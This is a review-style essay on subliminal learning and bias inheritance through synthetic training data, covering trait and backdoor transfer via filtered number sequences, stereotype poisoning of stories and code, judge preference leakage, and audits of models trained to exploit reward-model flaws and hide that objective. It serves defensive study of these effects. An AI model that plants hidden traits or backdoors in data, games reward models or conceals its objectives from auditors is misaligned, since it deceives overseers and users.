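The teacher and the student start as copies of one model. The teacher gets an instruction such as "You love cats", followed by requests to continue sequences like 192, 437, 362. A program discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The student then trains on the remaining prompts and answers with ordinary SFT and never sees the instruction about cats. Afterwards, the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the student also picks up the preference when the teacher gets it from fine-tuning instead of an instruction.

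How often a student model picks up the trait depends heavily on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. One student named the cat 87 per cent of the time, while another, trained on the same data by a different method, did so 3 per cent of the time.

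Several controls rule out simple explanations. Numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction don't produce the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers within each answer. The preference also did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as it should have if the lists contained a code for "owl" that any model could read.

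Cloud and colleagues found the effect with code and written reasoning as well as numbers. A misaligned teacher could also pass on broad misalignment in the same way. The results were reliable for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through a commercial service whose training method isn't public. On an open Qwen model, they found the effect for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix.

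It is less clear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that teachers in these studies always favour the animal, so the student might learn to think of cats without learning to like them. However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a student never names the cat as its least favourite animal, which counts against this possibility.

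*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also learn a trait similar to the intended one. For example, models that should have learned to prefer wolves often name the wolverine. Feng and colleagues add that many students answer "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mention the teacher's animal in everyday answers. A test that only counts how often students name the teacher's animal in one-word answers would miss both effects.

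### The theorem on shared initialisation

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. If the teacher takes one small training step, and the student then takes a small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs, the student moves in a direction aligned with the teacher's step.

A short calculation shows why. Let δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J contain the derivatives of the model's outputs on some input with respect to its weights. For a small δ, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ. A student that reduces the squared difference with learning rate η moves its weights by ηJᵀJδ. The dot product of this move with the teacher's is

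δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖².

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. If the teacher's step lowered some loss, such as the loss on sentences that praise cats, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

In an example model with two weights, learning to praise cats moved the teacher's weights by (0.3, 0.1). On a number prompt, the output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 2 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 0.1 higher than that of the student, which still has the original weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step toward the teacher's output moves the student's weights by (0.01, −0.02). The second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two models' weight changes is still positive (0.003 − 0.002 = 0.001), so copying one number has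 made the student slightly more likely to praise cats.

A model uses many of the same weights to write numbers and to talk about animals. Changing what it says about cats therefore changes its numbers a little, and a copy of the original model trained to reproduce the changed numbers partly repeats the original change. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives differ from the teacher's, and the product above is no longer a square, so it can be negative.

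*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this in a toy case from the original paper. A small network classifies handwritten digits and also has extra outputs that its training ignores. The teacher learns the digits. The student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it classifies real digits much better than chance. The analysis predicts that the student needs the teacher's initial weights, that more of the skill transfers when there are more extra outputs, and that noise works better than real images because it activates every feature of the network. Experiments on the toy network confirmed all three predictions.

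The theorem's guarantee is strict only for a single training step. Over a long training run, part of the alignment remains alongside other influences. The theorem also fits the main experiment imperfectly, because a teacher instructed to love cats has the same weights as the student and has taken no training step.

### Steering vectors and divergence tokens

Blank and colleagues propose an explanation for cases where the teacher gets its preference from an instruction. They built a steering vector from the model's activations with and without the cat instruction, much as researchers build persona vectors. When they added this vector to a model without the instruction, the numbers it generated passed the preference on to the student. When they kept the instruction but removed the vector, the numbers had almost no effect on the student.

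Training installed a similar vector in the student. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the trait, so the vector is the main cause but not the only one. Across 16 animals, students acquired a preference more often when adding the vector directly could produce it, with a correlation of 0.75 on Qwen. This explains why preferences for some animals, including raccoons and frogs, never transfer: for four such animals, adding the vector had no effect.

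On this account, a vector for cats makes the model talk about cats and also shifts its choice of digits in a way specific to that model. The filter removes the talk of cats but not the shift in digits. The student learns the vector from the digits, so it starts talking about cats too. A different model represents cats differently, so the same digits don't correspond to any particular concept in it.

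Schrodi and colleagues looked for the signal in the text and traced it to divergence tokens, which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Hiding these tokens from the student during training eliminated the effect. This is compatible with the steering account, since a vector can only leave a trace by changing some of the digits.

### The dispute over LoRA

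In LoRA, the rank is the number of independent directions in which each added matrix can change the weights. Rank 1 allows only one direction, while full fine-tuning has no such limit.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students at a range of LoRA ranks. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and those for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. Transfer weakened at higher and lower ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning was a by-product of LoRA.

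The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of each conversation. Before training, Qwen named the wolf 8.9 per cent of the time. A rank-32 student trained and tested under Qwen's default prompt named it 50.4 per cent of the time. When tested with an empty prompt, the same student named the wolf 12.9 per cent of the time, and with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, 19.9 per cent.

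Feng and colleagues traced the inverted U to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used one rate for every rank, but low ranks need a much larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. The rank-1 student named the cat 87 per cent of the time, and the fully fine-tuned student did so 3 per cent of the time. The researchers reported each rank at the learning rate that produced the most transfer while the model still wrote coherent text, so these figures measure how strong the effect can get.

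Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference when given 500,000 different examples. Repeating examples was a poor substitute for adding different ones, as high-rank students showed less preference after 40 passes over 10,000 examples than after two passes over 25,800. A student can fit a small set by memorising it, but as the set grows, learning how the teacher chooses its numbers becomes simpler than memorising them. A copy of the teacher can learn this by adopting the teacher's preference.

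This agrees with their finding that penalties for moving far from the original weights made transfer stronger. Developers normally use such penalties, known as regularisation, to keep fine-tuning from changing the model's behaviour outside the task.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the optimiser. Blank and colleagues saw no transfer with plain SGD and argued that the effect needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, but Nief and colleagues saw transfer with SGD. Feng and colleagues also saw it with SGD when they trained on 100,000 different examples, but not when they repeated 10,000 examples for the same number of steps. Blank and colleagues used 10,000 examples, which may be why they saw no transfer.

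Subliminal learning is therefore not an artifact of LoRA, though LoRA makes it much easier to produce with little data. The finding about system prompts still holds, because Feng and colleagues tested their student models under the same prompt they had used in training. A developer who tests a model under one system prompt and releases it under another could easily miss an acquired trait.

### Transfer between different models

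In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) asked how much a teacher and student must share for a preference to pass from one to the other. They used families of small open models that differ in only one respect, such as the initial weights or the order of the pretraining data. They also trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the preference, then counted the students that had a stronger preference than every control.

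| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

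In every row, the count was at least three times what chance would plausibly produce. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared initial weights, but without them the effect is usually tiny. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a sufficient condition for transfer. In the OLMo family, sharing the initial weights made little difference once the pretraining text differed.

Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. Pythia models trained on the random numbers still showed 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer, so a developer can't count on shuffling the data to make it safe. OLMo models showed only 5 to 36 per cent, and earlier work on instruction-tuned models had found that similar changes removed most of the transfer.

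In a further experiment, the student wrote the training text itself and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, a method many developers use to train small models from large ones. The student acquired the teacher's animal preference even though the researchers had screened the text for mentions of the animal, and some of the preference remained when they also removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss. The teachers had acquired the preference through SDF. Those trained on documents that stated it at the beginning passed on much less of it than those trained on documents that stated it at the end, although both groups were about equally biased. Measuring a teacher's own bias is therefore not enough to predict what its students will learn.

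Traits transfer more strongly between model families when the teacher writes ordinary prose. In phantom transfer, a teacher with a liking for something, such as the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests, and a filter and a judge model remove answers that hint at it. Students from other families still pick up the liking. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found faint traces of the preference in the filtered text, which judges and people could often identify. Phantom transfer is therefore closer to a faint hint than to a signal hidden in digits.

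### Skills, backdoors and cheating

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traits more complex than a fondness for owls, which a one-line instruction can produce, transfer from teacher to student. The team included three of the original researchers. The teacher and student always came from the same model.

| What the teacher had learned | What the student trained on | Student's result | Comparison |
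|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a phrase | Answers to ordinary requests | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number sequences | French for 23.5% of such prompts | 0% for male names |
| Cheating at chess against a computer | Number sequences | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |
| Predicting the outputs of a small random network | Word lists and ordinary answers | Explained 38% of the variance | 27% for a linear formula |

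The French result is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The student learned it from data that contained neither names nor French. In the chess case, students that trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher, or from one with random changes to its activations, tried to cheat in at most 7.3 per cent of games, so the effect depended on the numbers coming from a teacher that cheats.

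Steering vectors don't fully explain the skills. The best vector the researchers found raised letter-counting accuracy to 48.8 per cent, less than the student achieved, and the steered model gave no correct answers for counts beyond the training range.

Except for letter counting, the results in the table come from students that matched the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which contain far more information than the text. When the student trained only on the words the teacher wrote, it explained none of the variance in the random network's outputs. The backdoor did transfer through text alone in another version of the experiment, which used 4.5 million number sequences. Dubiński and colleagues chose these traits as measurable stand-ins for hidden loyalties and similar kinds of misalignment, but nobody has shown that such misalignment transfers.

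### Social bias through stories and code

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, tested a more practical danger. Teacher models with weakened safety training and a stereotype in the system prompt wrote stories and computer code. Filters removed every example that referred to the stereotyped group, even indirectly. The students were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, each trained mainly on data from a teacher of its own family.

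The test was BBQ, a benchmark of questions that don't contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people committed a crime. The right answer is always "unknown". The score is

bias = β · (1 − accuracy) · 100,

where β measures how strongly the model's answers lean towards the stereotype. A model with β = 0.5 that recognises 60 per cent of the questions as unanswerable scores 20.

Averaged over four stereotypes, training on stories raised the score by 25.2 points for Llama, 19.5 for Mistral and 16.4 for OLMo. Training on code raised it by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points, respectively. These are the highest values each model reached during training, so they overstate the typical effect. But the changes were specific to the stereotyped group. After three passes over stories written under a stereotype about Muslims, Llama's score rose by 31.7 points for Muslims and fell by 3.0 for other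 religions. Mathematics data had almost no effect, perhaps because the teacher has few choices when writing a correct solution.

Most of the effect seems to depend on combining the stereotype in the prompt with the weakened teacher. The full method raised Llama's score by 21.6 points and the weakened teacher alone raised it by 4.7, but the score fell by 3.4 points when a teacher with intact safety training wrote the stories. Cho and colleagues attribute about 78 per cent of the effect to the stereotype, which is misleading because the stereotype didn't raise the score without the weakened teacher.

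Data from a different model family had a much weaker effect. Llama's stories raised Mistral's score by 6.6 points, while Mistral's own stories raised it by 19.3. Llama's stories lowered OLMo's score by 2.7 points. This matches the pattern for number sequences. But the stories may also contain faint hints like those in phantom transfer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The researchers report that the models largely kept their general ability, with scores on science, mathematics and programming tests changing by at most 0.12 percentage points. That figure is doubtful. The usual programming test has 500 problems, so each problem is worth 0.2 points, and the reported changes of 0.03 to 0.05 could only be averages over several runs. If the numbers are fractions instead of percentage points, Llama's science score fell by 12 points, and ordinary benchmarks might well reveal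 the damage.

### The log-linearity screen

Cho and colleagues also propose a way to detect such data before training. It relies on an approximate regularity called log-linearity:

log p(r | q, s) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(q, r).

Here q is a request, r is a response and s is a system prompt. The formula represents the system prompt's effect as a direction, ψ(s), and each request-response pair as a point, φ(q, r). If a stereotype in the system prompt made every story very slightly more likely, training on each story moves the student very slightly in the stereotype's direction, and these shifts add up over thousands of stories.

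The screen measures this for a suspected stereotype s. For every example, it computes

w = log p(r | q, s) − log p(r | q),

the amount by which the stereotype makes the response more likely. It then compares the average w with the averages for 20 neutral sentences of the same form, such as one about volcanoes instead of a religious group. Suppose that the stereotype's average is 0.050, while the neutral averages centre on 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.008. The stereotype is 3.75 standard deviations above the rest, and the screen flags anything above 3.

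It flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six with a religious stereotype but only one of six with a gender stereotype, and it generally worked best for the biases that transferred most strongly. Twelve neutral datasets are too few to show that false positives are rare, since a screen that wrongly flagged one in five neutral datasets would still pass all twelve about 7 per cent of the time.

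The user has to guess the stereotype. They also need the model that wrote the data, because scoring with a model from another family caused false alarms. Someone who downloads stories of unknown origin doesn't know which stereotype to test for or which model wrote them. Testing a thousand guesses would also produce several false alarms by chance at this threshold.

### Emergent misalignment and the limits of filtering by content

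Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it became misaligned on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. This is surprising because a security expert can see the fault in the training examples, but not that it will affect how the model talks about other subjects. Later work found the same effect with other narrow faults, including subtly dangerous advice about extreme sports, and Cho and colleagues used it to weaken their teacher models.

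Filtering by content can prevent emergent misalignment if it targets the narrow fault in the training data. A scan for security flaws would remove the insecure code, but a scan for hostile or unethical statements would miss it. It is hard to know which faults matter, though. Machine learning researchers did only slightly better than chance when Ye and colleagues asked them to predict a dataset's side effects.

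A stricter filter doesn't help with number sequences because nothing in them refers to the trait. Filters for prose can remove some hints of the trait, but evidently not all. Defences can also act during training, but according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing preventive methods such as inoculation prompting require the developer to know the trait in advance.

A penalty for drifting from the original model can confine emergent misalignment to its narrow field, but Feng and colleagues found that similar penalties strengthen subliminal learning. They conclude that an audit of synthetic data has to consider how the developer will train on it, because the same file can be harmless in one training run and change the model in another.

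The most useful thing to know about such a file is which model wrote it. Data from a model unrelated to the one being trained carries much less risk, at least when it consists of numbers. But developers often have good reasons to use a related model, as Maiya and colleagues did in their character training and Anthropic did with its documents about Claude's constitution. If the model writing the data has an unnoticed flaw, checking the documents against the constitution may not stop the trained model from picking it up.

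## Bias in released models and the means of detecting it

Generated data can bias a model because the developer wanted the bias, because the generator has a bias nobody noticed, or because a supplier of training data planted one. A developer's objective usually appears in a specification or a set of prompts, where a reader can look for it. An unnoticed bias has no such record, and a supplier who tampers with data will try to hide the tampering.

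A bias that one company deliberately trains into its model can spread to another developer's model by accident. For example, if a company trains its model to avoid a political subject, a developer who trains a second model on the first one's answers may reproduce the avoidance without knowing it exists.

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the bias themselves. Inheritance is harder to prove in a released model, because outsiders rarely know what data the developer used. Two models with the same political leaning may have trained on the same websites, and later training can add or remove a bias.

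### DeepSeek-R1 and the models trained on its answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller models trained on R1's output, so outsiders can compare a generator with its students. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors even when it runs on a user's own machine. They started from subjects censored on the Chinese internet, dropped every prompt that any of three other models flagged as unsafe, and kept those that R1 censored. R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97 per cent of these cases, and refused in the rest.

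The six students are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 samples. They censored between 0.15 and 0.30 per cent of the prompts, mostly questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4 per cent. The figures show that hardly any of R1's censorship transferred to the students, although *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan, cites this work as showing that it transfers to distilled models.

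The reason is probably that DeepSeek's training samples contained very few censored answers, since censorship passes on easily when the data contains examples of it. In a separate test, Naseh and colleagues added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a Qwen model with seven billion weights on the mixture. Ten added answers made the model censor 82 per cent of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and 30 made it censor 95.5 per cent. Its scores on mathematics and science stayed about the same, but it also began to censor other sensitive subjects. The share of censored answers needed was close to the 2 per cent of conflicting examples that overrode a charter in the Dispatch task.

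The comparison gives no rates for the Qwen and Llama models before DeepSeek trained them, so it can't show where the few remaining cases came from. It also counts only refusals and stock answers, so it would miss a model that gives long, slanted answers.

### Social and political leanings

Stereotyping seems to pass from teacher to student more readily than R1's censorship did, though the evidence from existing models is weaker than it looks. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models that learned to reason in different ways. On benign prompts, models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped answers 10.5 per cent of the time, against 4.9 per cent for ordinary instruction-tuned models. Toxicity differed much less, at 20.3 per cent against 17.7, and the distilled models leaked less private information.

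A biased student model may have learned its teacher's stereotypes, but fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training regardless of who wrote the data. To separate these causes, a researcher needs to compare students that differ only in their teacher's bias.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to side with one group or the other. These copies then answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, covering commonsense reasoning, general knowledge and school mathematics. The researchers trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers.

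The researchers took each student's answers that matched either group and scored the student by the share that matched the first. Students of teachers that favoured the first group always scored higher than students of teachers that favoured the second. This held for party, education and religion, across all three test sets and all three student models. Shared web data can't explain the difference, since both students in a pair started from the same weights.

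The result is surprising because preferences hidden in number sequences barely pass between model families. Some of the bias may be visible in the general-knowledge answers, since that set includes questions on ethics and foreign policy, but school mathematics leaves much less room for opinion. The researchers also trained their teacher models to take sides, so the experiment doesn't show how much bias a mildly biased commercial generator would pass on.

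Training directly on opinions can strengthen a mild leaning. When Liu, Xu and colleagues varied the share of examples that gave one group's answer, the trained models gave the majority's answer more often than it appeared in the data. Models trained on a 70 to 30 split, for example, sided with the larger group more than 70 per cent of the time. Models that reasoned before answering stayed close to the proportions in the data.

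A second round of SFT on a balanced corpus brought the models back to an even split, but a balanced score can hide an earlier bias. The researchers tested this by partly undoing the last stage of training. Among models trained in two stages, those whose second stage had reversed an earlier party preference switched sides on 48 to 59 per cent of the questions where they had followed their new party. Models that had kept the same preference throughout switched on at most 1 per cent. An audit based only on stated opinions would give both kinds of model the same score.

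A generator can also introduce a bias when its prompts don't ask for one. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write professional biographies, then trained the same model on a mixture of these and real ones. Generated text made up 5 to 50 per cent of the mixture. The trained model became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. Most of the prompts asked for some form of gender bias, but one set was neutral, and that set led to the largest disparities in a test of hiring recommendations.

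Li, Chen and colleagues attribute this to gender imbalance in the model's output. A developer who checked only the prompts for bias would have approved the set that did the most harm in that test.

### Preference leakage

A bias is also harder to find when the model used as a judge shares it. Developers often use the same model, or a close relative, to write training data and to grade the result. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether such judges favour models trained on their own output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, starting from versions that had only been pretrained, to rule out instruction data from other models as a cause. They then had the three generators judge the trained models against each other.

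Write WR(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives to the student of generator i, and A(i, j) for the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). The preference leakage score is

½ · [ (WR(i, i) − A(i, j)) / A(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − A(j, i)) / A(j, i) ].

If each judge prefers its own student in 60 per cent of comparisons, both averages are 50 per cent and the score is 20 per cent. If both judges prefer the same student 60 to 40, the score is zero, so a real difference in quality doesn't count as leakage.

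| Generators that also act as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The last row doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are fair judges. If they have similar preferences, each will favour the other's student as much as its own, and the score can't detect this shared bias.

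The leakage seems to come largely from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to do so identified the right student 82 per cent of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognises a text is therefore a poor test of its independence.

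The effect was larger when the generator and the judge were more closely related. For GPT and Gemini with Mistral students, the score was 23.6 per cent when the generator was also the judge, 8.9 per cent when the judge was a different model from the same series, and 2.8 per cent when it came from another series in the same family. Training the students with DPO on the generators' preferences, instead of SFT on their answers, reduced the score from 23.6 to 5.2 per cent.

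Public leaderboards provide much weaker evidence. Li, Sun and colleagues treat three Vicuna models as students of GPT-4. On average, these models ranked 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. A difference this small across three models could have many causes, including a general preference for their format.

The obvious precaution when auditing for bias is to use a judge unrelated to the generator. A developer who has some human judgements can also use them to correct the judge's scores. In one test, this correction reduced a measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

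### Readable corpora and shared generators

Generated data has an advantage over web text for anyone looking for bias. A developer can keep the prompts and the full corpus, and can also regenerate the corpus with one instruction changed to see what that instruction did. Nobody can do this with millions of web pages written for their authors' own purposes. Web text now includes generated text too, and *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) argues that any large web crawl must be presumed to contain an unknown amount of it. A developer who generates a corpus knows which model wrote it.

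One concern about synthetic data is that many developers generate it with the same few models. Li, Sun and colleagues note that developers commonly use the most advanced models, such as GPT-4, both to write data and to judge results. A slight bias in one popular generator could then appear in hundreds of models from unrelated companies, and comparing those models with each other would not reveal it because they would all share it. Web text is biased too, but the people who wrote it don't all have the same biases.

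I think the advantage holds for objectives that a developer states openly, since a reader can compare the documents with the specification. It is much weaker for a generator's unnoticed traits. Subliminal learning shows that readers can't find some of these traits by inspecting the data, and they can detect the gender imbalance in the biographies only by counting. Using several unrelated generators should dilute the quirks of each one, though it won't remove a bias they share.

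Someone could also exploit the same weakness deliberately. Cho and colleagues describe their stereotyped stories and code as a supply-chain vulnerability, because a buyer could read the files, run standard benchmarks on the trained model and find nothing wrong. A supplier could also have a commercial motive. *Distill to Detect* (2026) tests a method for exposing hidden biases. The test uses a Llama model with a secret preference for Fanta, which represents a model that covertly advertises a product. The researchers chose a point in training when the preference had grown but a separate measure of leakage was still normal. The researchers in both studies planted the bias themselves, so the results show that such an attack is possible but are not evidence that anyone has carried one out.

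### The hidden-objective auditing game

If reading the data isn't enough, an auditor has to examine the trained model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. They then tested whether investigators who knew nothing about this objective could find it.

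They first trained the model on generated documents about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also began exploiting flaws that were described only in the documents, much as a model in alignment midtraining can apply rules that no demonstration covers. Further training taught it not to reveal its objective of exploiting the flaws.

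Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can interpret more easily. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

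Four teams are too few to show whether access to the weights or to the data mattered more. But outsiders usually have no more access to a commercial model than the team that failed had.

Researchers also can't learn from a single model which training methods make an objective hard to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring one country. The models don't disclose the behaviour when asked. An automated investigator examined them with different sets of tools, and the most useful tools had other models write varied prompts for the model being examined.

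Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. More thorough training against confessing made both kinds harder to audit. A developer worried about tampering therefore cannot assume that an audit able to find beliefs implanted with documents would also find a habit learned from ordinary-looking conversations.

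### Traces in activation differences

An auditor who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can compare the two models directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this with text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They run both models on 10,000 web documents, look at the first five tokens of each, and compute

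δ = average of (h_after − h_before),

where h is a model's internal activation at its middle layer. They do this separately for each of the five positions. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model talks about cakes, δ should contain nothing about cakes on a page about football. In practice it often does.

To interpret δ, the researchers translate it into the words it makes more likely, and they add a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions. For a model trained on false documents about baking, the words included "Culinary", and with δ added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something like a baking manual. For a model that had learned to love cats from number sequences, the list was full of words about cats, although the training data never mentioned them.

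They then gave these results to an investigator based on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 fine-tuned models. After asking each model up to five more questions, it identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases. An investigator that could only chat with the models, but could ask 50 questions, did so in 39 per cent. For detailed descriptions, the success rates were 30 and 1 per cent.

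Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss slightly by making text about baking more likely in every context. They tested this by resetting the activations along δ to their original values. The loss rose on the fine-tuning documents, as expected, and fell on ordinary web text in two of the three models.

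This also explains why mixing in other data weakens the trace. When many of the documents are about football or tax law, a constant bias toward baking raises the loss on them. Adding one web document for every ten synthetic ones reduced the trace considerably, and with equal amounts the investigator no longer identified the purpose on average. Mixing also weakened the implanted belief in the smallest Llama model, but much less in the others. Slocum and colleagues already mixed their synthetic documents with an equal number of web pages, so developers may remove most of the trace without meaning to.

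The method should therefore work best on a narrow change made late in training, such as fine-tuning on a small dataset from a single supplier. It could find such changes even when the researchers compared the final model with the base version that preceded chat training. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. A political leaning spread thinly through a large and varied corpus would probably go undetected too.

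### Screening data before training

Checking the data first takes fewer resources than training a model and auditing it. The log-linearity screen requires the user to guess the bias. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) try to name it without a guess. They convert each answer in a suspect dataset into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract the embedding of a clean answer. They then search an open list of candidate topics for the one that best matches the difference.

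The correlation between the named topic and the true one, where 1 is perfect identification and about 0 is guessing, was 0.83 when the teacher that wrote the data was known and 0.46 when it was not. Different teachers seem to express the same bias through different words, so a signature learned from one model is an unreliable guide to another.

SynthSentry answers a simpler question, which is how much of a corpus looks generated. It needs no access to the generator and no labels. The program measures three properties of the text: how varied its vocabulary is, how quickly its rarer phrases die out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable it is. Generated text tends to have less variety, fewer rare phrases and less disagreement. The score is

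s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)],

where f holds the three measurements, μ their averages in a sample of text known to be older than widespread text generation, and Σ their covariances in that sample. The covariances stop the score from counting the same oddity twice when two measurements usually move together.

The tests were very small. On 36 artificial corpora, the score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true share of generated text, but vocabulary alone did better, at 0.97. The generated part consisted of repetitive sentences that the researchers wrote by hand, which are easy to detect by vocabulary. After the researchers improved how they set the threshold, the program wrongly flagged 4 to 7 per cent of documents in a separate test on clean text, against a target of 5 per cent. They warn that it could also flag plain-language material and writing by non-native speakers, so removing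 everything with a high score could make a corpus less diverse.

SynthSentry does not identify which model wrote a text or what bias it contains, so it could pass a human-written corpus full of propaganda and flag a harmless generated encyclopedia. The method also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it. Myakala and colleagues did not test text from models trained on other models' output, although that problem motivated the work. Screening a billion tokens on one processor core took an estimated 3,700 to 7,000 hours, though better hardware would reduce this. SynthSentry may help a developer decide which parts of a web crawl to examine, but it is of little use for a corpus already known to be synthetic.

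### Disclosure of synthetic data in the EU

Knowing the generator helps with several of these checks, but only the developer can reliably disclose it. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for what the summary must contain.

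While the Commission was drafting the template, rightsholders and non-governmental organisations wanted the summary to include information on the model that generated any synthetic data and on how the provider cleaned the data, according to slides from the Commission's AI Office (2025). The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists synthetic data among the sources that a summary must cover, alongside public and private datasets, scraped text and user data. CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* adds that the template calls for details of how the provider generated the synthetic data.

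According to the AI Office's slides, the rules are meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. Auditing for bias is a different purpose, and someone looking for an inherited leaning would also want the generator's prompts, the filter and at least a sample of the corpus. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 omits even the amount and purpose of the synthetic data.

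A bias can also pass through several companies before it reaches a user. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a company that modifies a model must report only the content it used for the modification, so anyone tracing a bias further back needs the original provider's summary. Providers that continue training after release must update their summaries every six months, or sooner after a material change, so a model may have been in use for months before its summary includes the data that changed it.
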